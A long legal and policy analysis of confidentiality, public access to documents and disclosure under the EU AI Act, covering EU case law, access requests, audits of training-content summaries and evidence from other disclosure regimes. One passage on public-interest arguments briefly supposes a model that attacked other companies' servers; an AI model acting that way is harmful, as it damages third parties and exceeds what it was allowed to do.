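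In 1986 the Court of Justice required a hearing, a reasoned decision and time to sue before the Commission discloses information that a company claims is a business secret. Lawyers call this the "AKZO procedure" (IP Glossary, *AKZO Procedure*). The court also held that a complainant may never see a competitor's business secrets, because companies could otherwise file complaints just to obtain them. This matters for the AI Act because companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain about its developer. Regulation 2026/1755 lets them comment before the Commission closes a case but gives them no access to the file.

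The regulation contains a quick version of the AKZO procedure. If the Commission believes that information isn't really secret, or that an overriding interest justifies disclosing it even if it is, the Commission informs the company, which has one week to object. The Commission can then issue a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before disclosing anything.

In competition cases, the Commission must also give written notice, consider comments and issue a reasoned decision, under rules from 2001 quoted in a judgment that the Dutch publisher Sdu reproduces. Disputes about confidentiality in those cases are decided by a hearing officer independent of the department running the investigation. The regulation on AI proceedings doesn't provide for a hearing officer. This is a weakness compared with competition law, and it makes it more important that companies can go to court.

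That judgment, *Pergan v Commission* (2007), also shows that the Commission's duty of secrecy can cover more than commercial data. The Commission had mentioned in a cartel decision that Pergan took part in the cartel. Because the decision wasn't addressed to Pergan, the company couldn't contest the finding. The court held that the Commission had to keep the finding confidential. If a decision against one AI developer mentioned that a second developer had failed to notify a model, the second developer could likewise ask the Commission to remove the passage before publication.

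To prevent publication during its lawsuit, the company must also ask the court for interim relief, and may have only a week to do so. It must show that it has a plausible case and would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. The president of the General Court can grant a provisional order before hearing the Commission's side.

Financial losses usually don't count as irreparable, because a court can award compensation later. In *Commission v Pilkington* (2013), the Commission wanted to publish a fuller version of its decision on a car-glass cartel, including information about customers, products and prices. The vice-president of the Court of Justice upheld an order barring it from publishing this information until the main case ended. He reasoned that nobody could later find out who had read it or how they had used it, so nobody could calculate the damage. When judging the harm, the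 court also had to assume that the information was secret, as Pilkington claimed.

A developer that went to court to stop the Commission from publishing a new model's exact compute figure would have a good chance of succeeding. It would probably have less chance of keeping the model's name off the list, because the court would have to find it plausible that the name is a secret.

The Court of Justice confirmed in *Evonik Degussa v Commission* (C-162/15 P, March 2017) that commercial information is presumed to lose its confidentiality after five years. A company can rebut this presumption only by showing that the information is still an essential part of its own or another party's commercial position. A compute figure notified in August 2025 would therefore normally lose its protection in August 2030, but a developer could still protect a training method that it continues to use.

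Evonik had cooperated with the Commission in return for leniency, and objected when the Commission planned to publish details Evonik had supplied. The court ruled that the Commission may never quote the leniency statement itself, but may quote the supporting documents if they contain no secrets. It also ruled that the hearing officer should have considered Evonik's argument that it had legitimately expected the Commission to keep the details confidential. A developer could make a similar argument if the Commission had promised in writing to keep a notification secret.

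The Commission had announced its plan to Evonik in 2011, so the dispute lasted more than five years. A compute figure would be out of date after a court case that long, so even a developer that lost would have kept it secret for as long as competitors were interested in it.

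## Can a member of the public obtain a notification by asking for it?

Journalists and researchers can ask the Commission for unpublished documents under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access to documents. The law covers documents that companies have sent to the Commission, so anyone entitled to use it can request a notification. A request for a full notification would probably fail while the model is still competitive. A request for the names of notified models has a better chance, at least for models already on sale.

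Article 78 of the AI Act doesn't rule out a request for a notification, and the Act contains no exemption from Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access to documents. When the same question came up under the DSA, the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* concluded that neither the DSA nor Regulation 1049/2001 prevailed over the other. In *Bank Austria*, the General Court had already held that information the public has a right to see can't count as a professional secret. Whether a notification stays confidential therefore depends on the exceptions in Regulation 1049/2001.

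### How a request works

Any EU citizen can apply, and so can any person or organisation based in a member state. The Commission also accepted requests from everyone else until December 2024, when it adopted rules of procedure that ended this (European Commission, 2024). Applicants must give their real name and a postal address. They don't have to give reasons, but reasons matter if they want to argue that the public interest outweighs an exception.

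The procedure has up to four steps:

1. The responsible department has 15 working days to reply, and can extend this by another 15 if the request is complex or bulky.
2. If it refuses all or part of the request, the applicant has 15 working days to ask the Commission's Secretariat-General to reconsider. Applicants did this 697 times in 2025, according to the European Commission.
3. The Secretariat-General has the same 15 working days, plus a possible extension. If it misses the deadline, the applicant can treat its silence as a refusal.
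4. The applicant can then complain to the Ombudsman or, within two months, ask the General Court to annul the refusal.

If everybody uses the maximum time, the first three steps take 75 working days, or about three and a half months.

Private parties can rarely sue the Commission for failing to publish the list, but a refusal of access is a decision addressed to the applicant, who can always challenge it in court. The court can annul the refusal but can't release the document itself. After an annulment, the Commission decides again and may refuse again for a better reason.

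The right of access covers only existing documents, so the Commission doesn't have to create a new one, for instance by compiling information from several others. In *Typke v Commission* (2017), the Court of Justice relaxed this rule for databases, holding that data counts as an existing document if officials can extract it with the search tools they already have.

The Commission can also reply that it has no such document. EU courts presume that this is true, but applicants can rebut the presumption. When a New York Times journalist asked for text messages between the Commission's president and the head of Pfizer, the Commission said it didn't hold any. The General Court (2025) found that it had given no plausible explanation for not having them. According to the right-to-information campaign group Access Info, the court annulled the refusal because the Commission hadn't searched adequately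 or given proper reasons.

### When the Commission may refuse

Under Article 4(2) of Regulation 1049/2001, the Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, the purpose of an investigation, or court proceedings, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It normally must examine each document and explain how releasing it would do harm. The risk must be reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical. If an exception covers only some passages, the Commission must black them out and release the rest.

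The applicant has to show an overriding public interest in disclosure. As the General Court (2026) summarised the case law, the applicant must identify a specific interest and show how disclosing the particular document would help protect it. General appeals to transparency aren't enough, and they carry less weight for documents from an administrative procedure, such as the supervision of a company, than for documents about the making of a law.

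For some kinds of documents, EU courts let the Commission presume that disclosing anything in the file would do harm, without examining each document individually. The courts have accepted these "general presumptions" for state aid, merger control, cartel cases, infringement proceedings against member states and the EU's anti-fraud investigations. The rules for these procedures give outsiders no access to the file and bind the Commission to secrecy, and the courts reasoned that public access would undermine that system.

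The most relevant of these judgments is *Commission v Agrofert* (2012), on merger control. Companies planning a large merger must notify the Commission, and the court accepted the presumption for documents that the Commission exchanges with them. A developer's notification under the AI Act is also compulsory and also starts a confidential dialogue with the regulator.

The rules of December 2024 list the procedures to which the Commission applies a presumption. They include the DSA, the Digital Markets Act (DMA, a law on the market power of large platforms) "and comparable administrative procedures". The AI Act was already in force but isn't on the list, so the Commission would have to rely on the phrase about comparable procedures to apply the presumption to it.

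It is unsettled whether that would be lawful. Privacy International objects in *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* that no Court of Justice judgment supports a presumption for the DMA or the DSA. Two lawsuits against the new rules were pending in November 2025. The rules also seem too strict because they let applicants overcome the presumption only by proving an overriding public interest. Under the Court's case law, applicants can also show that the presumption doesn't cover a particular document.

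The General Court had a chance to clarify the matter in *Batchelor v Commission*, decided in February 2026. A lawyer for ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had asked for internal documents about the company's designation as a "gatekeeper" under the DMA. The designation procedure closely resembles the one in Article 52 of the AI Act, since under both a company above certain thresholds must notify the Commission and may contest its classification. The Commission argued that designation was similar to a competition investigation and that the presumption therefore applied.

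The court left this argument open and upheld the refusal because ByteDance was suing the Commission over the designation, and the internal documents would have revealed the Commission's position on the disputed points. This reason wouldn't justify withholding a notification, which contains the company's statements, not the Commission's views.

### The request for X's risk assessment

The closest precedent is the DSA. Very large platforms must assess every year how their services could harm society, send the Commission a report, and publish it within three months of receiving an independent audit. They may remove confidential information from the published version.

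X, formerly Twitter, submitted its first report on 14 September 2023. On 26 September Alexander Fanta, a journalist at the investigative outlet Follow the Money, asked the Commission for it. The Commission refused on 8 November, citing X's commercial interests.

Fanta (2023), in *X's DSA risk assessment*, asked for a review the next day. He argued that disclosure could harm X only if it revealed much more than was already public, and that X had written the report to show how it was meeting its obligations to the public. He compared the report to a health inspector's report on a restaurant, which customers need to see to judge whether the restaurant is safe.

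The Commission should have answered by 30 November 2023, unless it extended the deadline. On 18 December it opened a formal investigation into X, partly because of the report, and it didn't answer until 20 June 2024. The refusal now relied on the investigation as well as on commercial interests, and on a general presumption covering the whole file. The Commission couldn't have relied on a formal investigation if it had replied by the original deadline, so its delay gave it a stronger argument.

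Its main reasons were:

- Only the parties to a DSA investigation have access to the file, and companies can expect professional secrecy, as in competition cases.
- Disclosure would make platforms and informants less willing to cooperate.
- Publishing the report before X did would deprive X of its right to remove confidential passages.
- Public reactions could interfere with the work of the auditors.

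Fanta complained to the Ombudsman in September 2024. X published a redacted version on 27 November 2024, the last day allowed. Fanta objected that key parts were missing, so the inquiry continued.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, rejected the presumption. Courts had accepted it for procedures in which the main purpose of the law is secrecy, but the DSA requires platforms to publish the document Fanta wanted, whether or not an investigation is under way, so the report can't all be sensitive. In November 2025 she recommended that the Commission examine the report individually, including the passages X had blacked out.

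The European Commission refused the request. It added that if X didn't reply to a consultation, it would have to judge for itself which passages were sensitive. It also classified the wish to scrutinise a platform's compliance as a private interest, and said that several private interests together don't amount to a public interest.

The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026) answered both points on 7 May 2026. The Ombudsman reasoned that if the company's failure to reply were a valid obstacle, no document written by an outsider could ever be released. On cooperation, she pointed out that platforms are legally obliged to provide the information and face fines if they don't. She also found that the risks of very large platforms, such as identity theft and violations of children's rights, affect society as a whole, and that the fast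 development of AI tools made timely information about these risks more important.

The Ombudsman closed the case with a finding of maladministration, which doesn't bind the Commission. More than two and a half years after Fanta's request, the Commission had given him only a reference to the version on X's website.

The Ombudsman's strongest argument applies to the names of the models in the class, which the Commission must publish, but not to a full notification, which nothing in the AI Act requires anyone to publish. The Commission's point about X's right to remove passages is weaker for the names. Under the DSA the platform publishes the report, but under Article 52(6) the Commission publishes the list, so answering a request early wouldn't take a decision away from the developer.

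### Requests about the AI Act

Researchers have already tested how the Commission handles requests for documents about general-purpose AI, though those documents were much less sensitive than notifications. The AI Office had warned respondents to its 2024 consultation on the rules for these models that it might publish their contributions.

In *Consultation on 'Trustworthy General-Purpose AI'*, Robert Gorwa of the WZB, a social science research centre in Berlin, asked the Commission on 8 January 2025 for all the replies to the consultation. The Commission extended its deadline to 19 February and missed it, then asked him to narrow his request. He limited it to 22 documents from providers of general-purpose models and argued that the Commission had no need to consult the companies, because they had accepted that their replies might be published. After he complained that the answer was long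 overdue, the Commission sent him two messages, with five and 14 attachments. The public record of the correspondence doesn't show whether these contained the companies' replies, and Gorwa hadn't recorded the outcome there.

Veale had made the same request from London a day earlier, in *All responses to the consultation on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI*. The Commission told him that it no longer accepted requests from non-EU citizens, but handled his anyway. He narrowed the request to 15 documents and received 16 attachments. He complained that many of the answers were missing because respondents had uploaded them as separate files. In September 2025 he asked for a formal review.

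A third researcher, Mateus Carvalho, asked in December 2025 for documents on the drafting of the Code of Practice, including submissions about systemic risk. According to the correspondence on AsktheEU, a website for such requests, the Commission missed its extended deadline and then proposed limiting the request to 15 documents. Carvalho objected that the limit had no legal basis. He eventually received three replies with 17 attachments in total.

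The status shown for Lanamäki, in *Stakeholder consultations on AI guidelines*, indicates that a request for responses to another AI Act consultation succeeded. So the Commission releases documents about the AI Act, but even harmless ones can take months, and it tries to limit how many it releases. Companies would object much more strongly to the release of their notifications than to the release of their opinions on a draft policy.

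### The medicines rulings

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU market, has been far more willing to disclose what companies send it. PTC Therapeutics had submitted a clinical study report on Translarna, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease, and MSD Animal Health had submitted toxicology reports on a flea and tick medicine for dogs. When others requested these reports, the EMA decided to release them with some redactions. Both companies sued, arguing that the reports were entirely confidential.

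PTC and MSD lost in the General Court in 2018, which held that no general presumption of confidentiality protected such reports. They appealed to the Court of Justice. Its Advocate General, who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide, sided with them on the presumption, but the Court dismissed both appeals in January 2020 (*PTC Therapeutics v EMA*, C-175/18 P, and *MSD Animal Health v EMA*, C-178/18 P). It held that an institution may apply a general presumption but doesn't have to. A company that objects has to point to specific passages and explain how their release would harm it, which PTC and MSD hadn't done.

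The EMA wanted to disclose the reports, so these rulings establish only that a company can't force an institution to apply a presumption. Somebody asking for a notification would need to stop an institution from using one, as Fanta needed to, and the rulings don't establish that an applicant can do that.

Still, they allow the Commission to examine a notification individually, even if the AI Act counts as a "comparable" procedure. They also mean that a developer couldn't prevent disclosure merely by objecting that everything in the notification is commercially sensitive.

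### A worked request

Suppose a researcher in Vienna writes to the Commission in January 2027. She asks for a document listing all the models companies have notified under Article 52, and for the full notification of one model that went on sale in the EU three months earlier.

A requester who wants the names first needs a document that contains them. The AI Office has put extra questions to providers of models with systemic risk, so it probably has some kind of list. If the Commission denied this, she could cite those questions as evidence, much as the journalist in the Pfizer case relied on reports that the messages existed. The Commission might instead argue that an official's working spreadsheet isn't a document, because its 2024 rules define a document "drawn up by the Commission" as one that the responsible person has approved for transmission. But the regulation on access to documents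 defines a document much more broadly, as any content on any medium, and the Commission's rules can't narrow that definition.

If there is no list, she could ask for the first page of every notification. More than 30 models are probably above the compute threshold, so the Commission would likely propose its usual limit of 15 documents. She couldn't get around the limit by splitting her request, because the General Court has ruled that out.

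Once the public list exists, the commercial-interests exception protects little more than the names of unreleased models. The Commission can black out those names, so it has no reason to refuse access to the whole notification.

The investigations exception also fits badly, because notifying a model is a routine duty and doesn't mean that the Commission suspects the developer of wrongdoing. The Commission would probably still invoke a presumption against disclosure. The researcher could reply with the Ombudsman's argument from the X case, that companies can't expect secrecy for information that the law requires to be public. Even in merger control, where the courts accept the presumption, the Commission publishes the names of the merging companies when they notify a merger.

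Her argument doesn't work for notified models that have since left the class, because the duty to publish doesn't cover them. She could avoid this by asking which models the Commission currently treats as having systemic risk. She should win this part on the merits, except for unreleased models, but she might need a court judgment to make the Commission comply.

Even if the Commission refuses the request, the researcher might learn how many notifications it holds. The Commission must normally describe the documents it withholds, at least by category, unless the description itself would cause harm. In *Batchelor*, it disclosed that there were 15 documents and sorted them into three groups.

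**The full notification.** This part would probably fail as a whole, because the Commission could rely on *Agrofert* and on the secrecy rules in the AI Act. If it did examine the notification individually, it would have to consult the developer unless the answer was obvious, and then decide for itself. The result would probably look like this:

| Part of the notification | Likely result | Reason |
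|---|---|---|
| Names of the model and the developer | Released | Already public |
| Date of the notification | Probably released | Reveals little about the business once the model is on sale |
| Training compute | Withheld | Recent, and useful to competitors if the developer has kept it secret |
| Method of estimating compute | Mostly withheld | May reveal the number of chips or the model's size |
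| Arguments against classification, if any | Mostly withheld | May describe training methods |

The notification date could be useful. If the developer had announced the training run in January and notified the Commission in June, the researcher would have grounds to ask whether it had met the two-week deadline.

A requester could in theory obtain the rest by showing an overriding public interest. Arguing that the public should know about powerful AI would be too general. A stronger argument would be specific, for example that the model had attacked other companies' servers and that the notification would show whether its developer had given the regulator correct information. The Commission would probably answer, as it did in the X case, that checking compliance is its own job. In *Batchelor*, the General Court accepted that sound administration and transparency are public interests but found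 them not pressing enough, and it treated other companies' wish to understand the Commission's reasoning as a private interest.

Even with a specific argument, a member of the public would struggle to explain why the public needs the exact compute figure. The figure has little to do with whether a model is safe to use, and the Commission can check it without publishing it.

Batchelor filed his request in November 2023 and lost 27 months later, in February 2026. He also had to pay the Commission's legal costs. A complaint to the Ombudsman is free, but the X case took 19 months and produced no document. After a delay of either length, a model from early 2027 would probably be out of date.

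Waiting can help an applicant, though. In a case about documents on the proposal for the AI Act, the Commission first withheld or redacted four of 14 documents because disclosure could have harmed international relations. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's refusal to give public access to documents* (2024) reports that the Commission later gave wider access because time had passed. Under the Commission's rules, applicants can file a new request for the same document if circumstances have changed. The researcher could therefore ask again for the withheld names once those models go on sale, and for the compute figure once the developer has replaced the model or published the number.

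## Does public disclosure help outsiders hold developers to account?

Anyone who asks the Commission for the names of notified models may wait years for an answer. A published list would give everyone the names immediately, and people could use them to check whether developers obey the AI Act. People would learn very little from the list about whether a model is safe, because careful and careless developers would get the same entry.

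### Who could use a list, and for what

A company that builds a product on somebody else's model has the most immediate use for a list. Article 89 of the Act lets it complain to the Commission about the developer, and the Commission has opened a channel for such complaints, according to The Brussels Times. The complaint must name the provisions the developer has allegedly broken and explain why. If the company believes the developer has concealed a serious incident, it must first show that the model belongs to the systemic-risk class, because Article 55 requires only developers of those models to report incidents. A list would let it cite the entry instead of arguing from compute estimates or benchmark scores, as it must now.

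Researchers need a list mainly to work out how many models lack published summaries of their Model Reports. If they find 25 summaries today, they can't tell whether those cover nearly all the models with systemic risk or only half. If the list had 40 entries, they would know which 15 models to ask about. Some of those 15 could lawfully have no published summary, since the Code of Practice doesn't always require one.

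Journalists could use a list to answer questions that officials avoid. In September the Commission refused to tell reporters which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU, and they could have found at least part of the answer in a list. Journalists could also save old copies of the list to notice when an entry disappeared.

Members of the European Parliament get better answers when they ask narrow questions. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the Commission gave the Polish member Piotr Müller a figure when he asked how many officials work on advanced models. With a public list, a member could ask why a particular model is not on it, and the Commission would find that harder to answer with general remarks about transparency.

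An employee of a developer may know how much compute a training run used but not whether the company notified the Commission. If the model has been on sale for six months and isn't on the list, the employee has a concrete reason to use the Commission's whistleblower tool. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower directive to infringements of the AI Act, and the directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true. A missing entry would help show such grounds, even if the Commission turned out to have accepted an exception.

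Authors, publishers and other rights holders would gain the least from the public list. They want to know which works a developer used for training, and the copyright duties apply to every general-purpose model, so whether a model is classed as having systemic risk matters little to them.

### How a list could expose a developer that didn't notify

Suppose Epoch AI estimates that a new model was trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model is still not on the list six months after going on sale. If such estimates are within a factor of two of the true figure about two times in three, and their errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 0.5% chance that the model is below the 10^25 threshold. If the estimate were 1.5 × 10^25, the chance would be about 28%, and the missing entry would prove little.

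A missing entry can also have innocent explanations:

- The Commission accepted the developer's argument that the model isn't among the most advanced.
- The product is a later version of a model that appears on the list under another name.
- The developer doesn't offer the model in the EU.
- The Commission hasn't updated the list.

Outsiders can check some of these, for example by trying to buy access from an EU country or by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of its rivals. For the rest, they have to ask the developer or the Commission. A developer with an exception could say so, though it may be reluctant to admit that its model is less capable than its rivals.

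Rival developers are probably the most likely to notice a missing entry. They can estimate compute better than most outsiders, and they have paid for safety work that the missing company may have avoided. But they could still overlook a model that its developer sells to only a few customers. If the list contained only names, it would not show that a company had notified six months late.

Mondaq reports that the Commission's formal requests for information on copyright in August went to companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data, which is a separate duty from notification. Anyone could have found those companies with a web search, but outsiders can't find a missing notification that way because they can see neither the notifications nor a list of models with systemic risk.

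### The audit of training-content summaries

The training-content summaries are also the closest thing to a test of whether public disclosure under the AI Act works. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has been collecting and grading them, using a method from the peer-reviewed paper *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026).

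The researchers turned the Commission's template into 242 small questions, such as whether the provider gives its name and, separately, whether it gives a contact address. An evaluator gives each answer 1 point if it is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 otherwise, then weights the score by importance. The averages produce two grades from A+ to F, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it).

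In January 2026 the researchers found four summaries, all from smaller developers, and also graded a similar-looking Microsoft document. Apertus, a publicly oriented Swiss model, scored 93% for transparency, and Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33%. Asked whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that the lab had found 39 summaries of training data by 7 August, five days after the Commission gained its power to fine. The lab graded 38 of them, mostly with a C for transparency and a C- to D for usefulness. It judged that 20 other models should have had a summary but didn't. Most providers named Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without stating which edition they had used, so rights holders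 couldn't check whether their pages were in it. The template asks which web domains the developer crawled, but the lab found no provider that named specific websites.

The lab's table has since grown. A copy of AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* from 2 December contains 80 summaries, of which the lab had graded 64, and 46 models that it believes lack one. For some of the best-known companies, the results were:

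| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models judged to lack a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| IBM | 0 | – | – | 4 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C | 0 |

Signing the Code of Practice seems to be a poor guide to whether a company publishes what the law requires. Meta refused to sign and has no gaps in this table, while IBM signed and has no summary. Google's high total may partly reflect a disagreement about what one summary can cover, since Google writes each summary for a whole family of models.

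One person graded each of the first five summaries, and a second person then went through the scores with the first. They recorded no disagreements, but this is weak evidence that the grades are reliable because the second person didn't score the documents independently. The researchers also counted optional fields as compulsory, to reward companies that disclose more than the minimum. A company can therefore lose marks for leaving out something the law doesn't require, so a C doesn't prove an infringement. The evaluators couldn't inspect the training data, so they couldn't confirm that even a summary graded A was honest.

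The researchers acknowledge in the paper that they had not tested their method with the rights holders whose needs the usefulness grade is supposed to reflect. Mozilla funded the work and employs one of the three authors.

The count of missing summaries is less certain than the grades. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lab couldn't tell whether Sol needed its own. Sol wouldn't need one if it were only a version of Luna. To compile its list, the Commission has to decide what counts as a single model, so a good list would settle many such cases.

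According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January that they were working to understand the requirements, and Mistral didn't respond. By then the template had been public for almost six months. The AI Accountability Lab, citing Euractiv, says the AI Office is investigating whether providers comply.

Criticism alone seems to have had little effect. Open Future complained in late 2025, in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, that major providers were releasing models without meeting even the template's reduced standard. In March 2026, according to Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, OpenAI, Google and xAI still hadn't published anything in the required form. Their summaries appeared only around the time the Commission became able to impose fines. In early August, the lab could find a summary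 from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. It found summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent after the Commission sent its formal requests. We don't know whether these companies had received requests, and the lab may just have searched better, but the timing suggests that the threat of enforcement had more effect than embarrassment.

The share of models with a summary changed little between August and December. The lab counted 39 summaries and 20 missing in August, or about 66%, and 80 summaries and 46 missing in December, or about 63%. These percentages are rough because one summary can cover several models.

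### Does disclosure turn into box-ticking?

The lab accuses most providers of trying to "box-tick their way out" of their obligations, and its examples support this. Microsoft, for instance, wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content, without saying whether it did. Orr (2026) argues more generally in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that such mandates won't build accountability while the practices, standards and reasons behind AI systems stay hidden.

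Martino Lena makes a related argument about safety documents. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted the model's refusals as successes, assuming the model was capable but unwilling. She considers this defensible, but points out that it is a choice about which mistake to prefer and that OpenAI presents it like any other technical detail. Outsiders can contest such a choice only if they recognize it as one. She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points where developers make such choices.

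These objections are strong against documents that companies write about themselves. They hardly apply to the list, because the Commission writes it, so a company can't fill an entry with vague sentences. A company could still describe its model misleadingly in the notification, but an official would read the notification and could ask for more information.

Another weakness of voluntary disclosure is that companies can stop. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators, from the sources of their data to the effects of their models after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 41 points for 13 companies, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Companies disclosed least about their training data, training compute, and how people use their models and with what effects.

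Part of the fall in scores comes from changes to the index itself. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) acknowledges that the researchers made several indicators stricter. They also added companies, including xAI and Midjourney, which scored only 14 points each. But some companies did become more secretive. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP, but it published no such figure in 2025.

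The 2024 edition of the index prompted companies to disclose more. The researchers asked companies to submit reports, and on average each company made new information public for almost 17 of the 100 indicators. These disclosures accounted for much of the improvement in the average score. The effect was short-lived for some companies, though, as Meta's score fell by 29 points the following year and Mistral's by 37.

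IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, but the lab in Dublin couldn't find a training-content summary from the company. The most likely explanation is that IBM publishes the information in another form, which is adequate for a patient researcher but not for an author looking for the standard document.

### What happened in other fields

The lab and the index measure how much companies disclose, not whether disclosure changes what they do. Economists have studied that question in other fields, and some well-known successes of disclosure look weaker on closer inspection.

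In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards (A, B or C) for restaurants to display in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) measured their effects using the different dates on which cities in the county made the cards compulsory. Inspection scores rose by about 5%. Restaurants with an A earned 5.7% more revenue, and those with a C earned 1% less. The paper also compared Los Angeles with the rest of California and found that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%.

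The health result did not hold up when Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined it with better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before the grades were introduced, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. They found the same drop in other southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading. The re-analysis doesn't refute the finding that customers paid attention to the cards, but it removes the best evidence that the cards made anyone healthier.

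The US Toxics Release Inventory is closer to the AI Act because companies report to a government, which then informs the public. It has published factories' own reports of their toxic emissions since 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that the reporting companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the first figures came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the 40 companies whose market value fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Reported emissions of the chemicals on the original list fell by almost half within about a decade.

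Researchers dispute how much of the reported decline was real and how much was due to disclosure. Other environmental rules became stricter in the same period, and there was no comparable group of factories that didn't have to report. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with air-quality monitors and found that large reported drops didn't always match the measurements. Factories also have to report a chemical only if they use more than a certain amount of it. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts could have come from factories dropping below these thresholds and no longer having to report.

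A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the AI Act's compute threshold, to stay off the list. If the list shrank as a result, it would look as though risk had fallen.

The best-designed of these studies concerns drinking water. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to tell customers each year about contaminants and violations, but only larger suppliers must mail the report to every customer. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, followed 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Those that had to mail reports reduced their violations by 30% to 44%. Customers generally can't switch to another water company, so embarrassment or political pressure must have caused the reduction.

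In all of these cases the public learned about performance, through a grade, a quantity or a violation. A list of names doesn't include this information, and a developer can't improve its entry by making its model safer. So there is little reason to expect a list to improve safety the way the water reports apparently reduced violations. It would probably mainly encourage companies to notify the Commission, and the Commission to follow up when they don't. Investors would also learn little from seeing OpenAI or Google on the list, since those names are expected. An unexpected name or absence would be more informative.

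### Would the label mislead people?

"Systemic risk" sounds like a warning, so a school choosing a chatbot might avoid a listed model and pick an unlisted one, even though only the listed model's developer must test its model for dangerous capabilities.

The label could also work as an advertisement, because it signals to customers that the model matches the most advanced ones. There is some evidence for this from banking, where international regulators have published a yearly list of global systemically important banks since 2011. Listed banks must hold more capital. *The Perennial Challenge to Counter Too-Big-to-Fail in Banking* (Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt, 2015) found that the stricter regulation lowered the banks' market value but that being listed partly offset this. Investors seem to have read the label as a sign that governments would rescue these banks. No government has promised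 to rescue an AI developer, so its benefit from the label would have to come from prestige, which is probably worth less.

Neither misunderstanding is a good reason to keep the names secret. Companies already advertise their models as "frontier" without an official list, and a sentence of explanation from the Commission would clear up most of the confusion.

### Can the AI Office do the job alone?

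Outsiders need no expertise to notice that a name is missing from the public list. Developers might argue that publishing further details has drawbacks and no benefits because only the AI Office can use them, and for exact compute figures and Model Reports this is largely right. Checking a developer's safety claims takes access to the model, its test results and often its staff, and a redacted document can't replace that access.

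The argument also assumes that the office has enough staff. In the reply to Müller, Commission Vice-President Virkkunen said it had more than 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, published in The New Indian Express in October 2026, gives a total of around 125. The two figures may count staff differently. If more than 30 models are above the compute threshold, the safety unit has little more than one person per model, and its staff also have to read the reports, handle incidents and follow up on requests for information.

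Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, adds that even fewer independent evaluators are qualified to test the most advanced models. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also considers the office understaffed. So does Harshvardhan Pandit, one of the researchers behind the audit in Dublin, who told AFP that the office needs far more people and technical expertise. American export controls have also constrained supervision, delaying the EU's testing of Anthropic's Mythos model by months.

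Outsiders can do some of the AI Office's routine work. A university lab has already built a database of training-content summaries that the Office can use, and other researchers could similarly check the list against compute estimates. Officials would have to read the resulting complaints, and some rivals would complain mainly to make trouble, but a complaint is quick to check if it names a model missing from the list and estimates its compute.

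A list would also let outsiders check the Commission. Its spokesman Regnier says the rules are working because they have forced companies to hand over information, but he declined to give details. Most of the developers concerned are American, and Washington has already objected to other EU investigations. If the Commission gave in to that pressure and left a company alone, a missing name on a public list would be one of the few signs outsiders could see.

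## What could a public list show without revealing trade secrets?

A list of model names alone would let outsiders notice if one was missing. Longer entries could also state when each model went on sale and why it is classified as having systemic risk, but developers may object to every extra field. EU authorities already deal with such objections in several other registers.

### How other EU registers separate public facts from secrets

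| Register | Public | Held back | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large platforms (DSA) | Company, service, type, user numbers, dates of enforcement steps | The text of some decisions | The Commission |
| High-risk AI systems (AI Act) | Provider, product, purpose, basic description of how it works, countries | Police, migration, asylum and border systems; most tests in real-world conditions | Legislators, who fixed the categories in the Act |
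| Clinical data (European Medicines Agency) | Reports on the trials behind a medicine | Personal data and a few commercial secrets | The company proposes, the agency decides |

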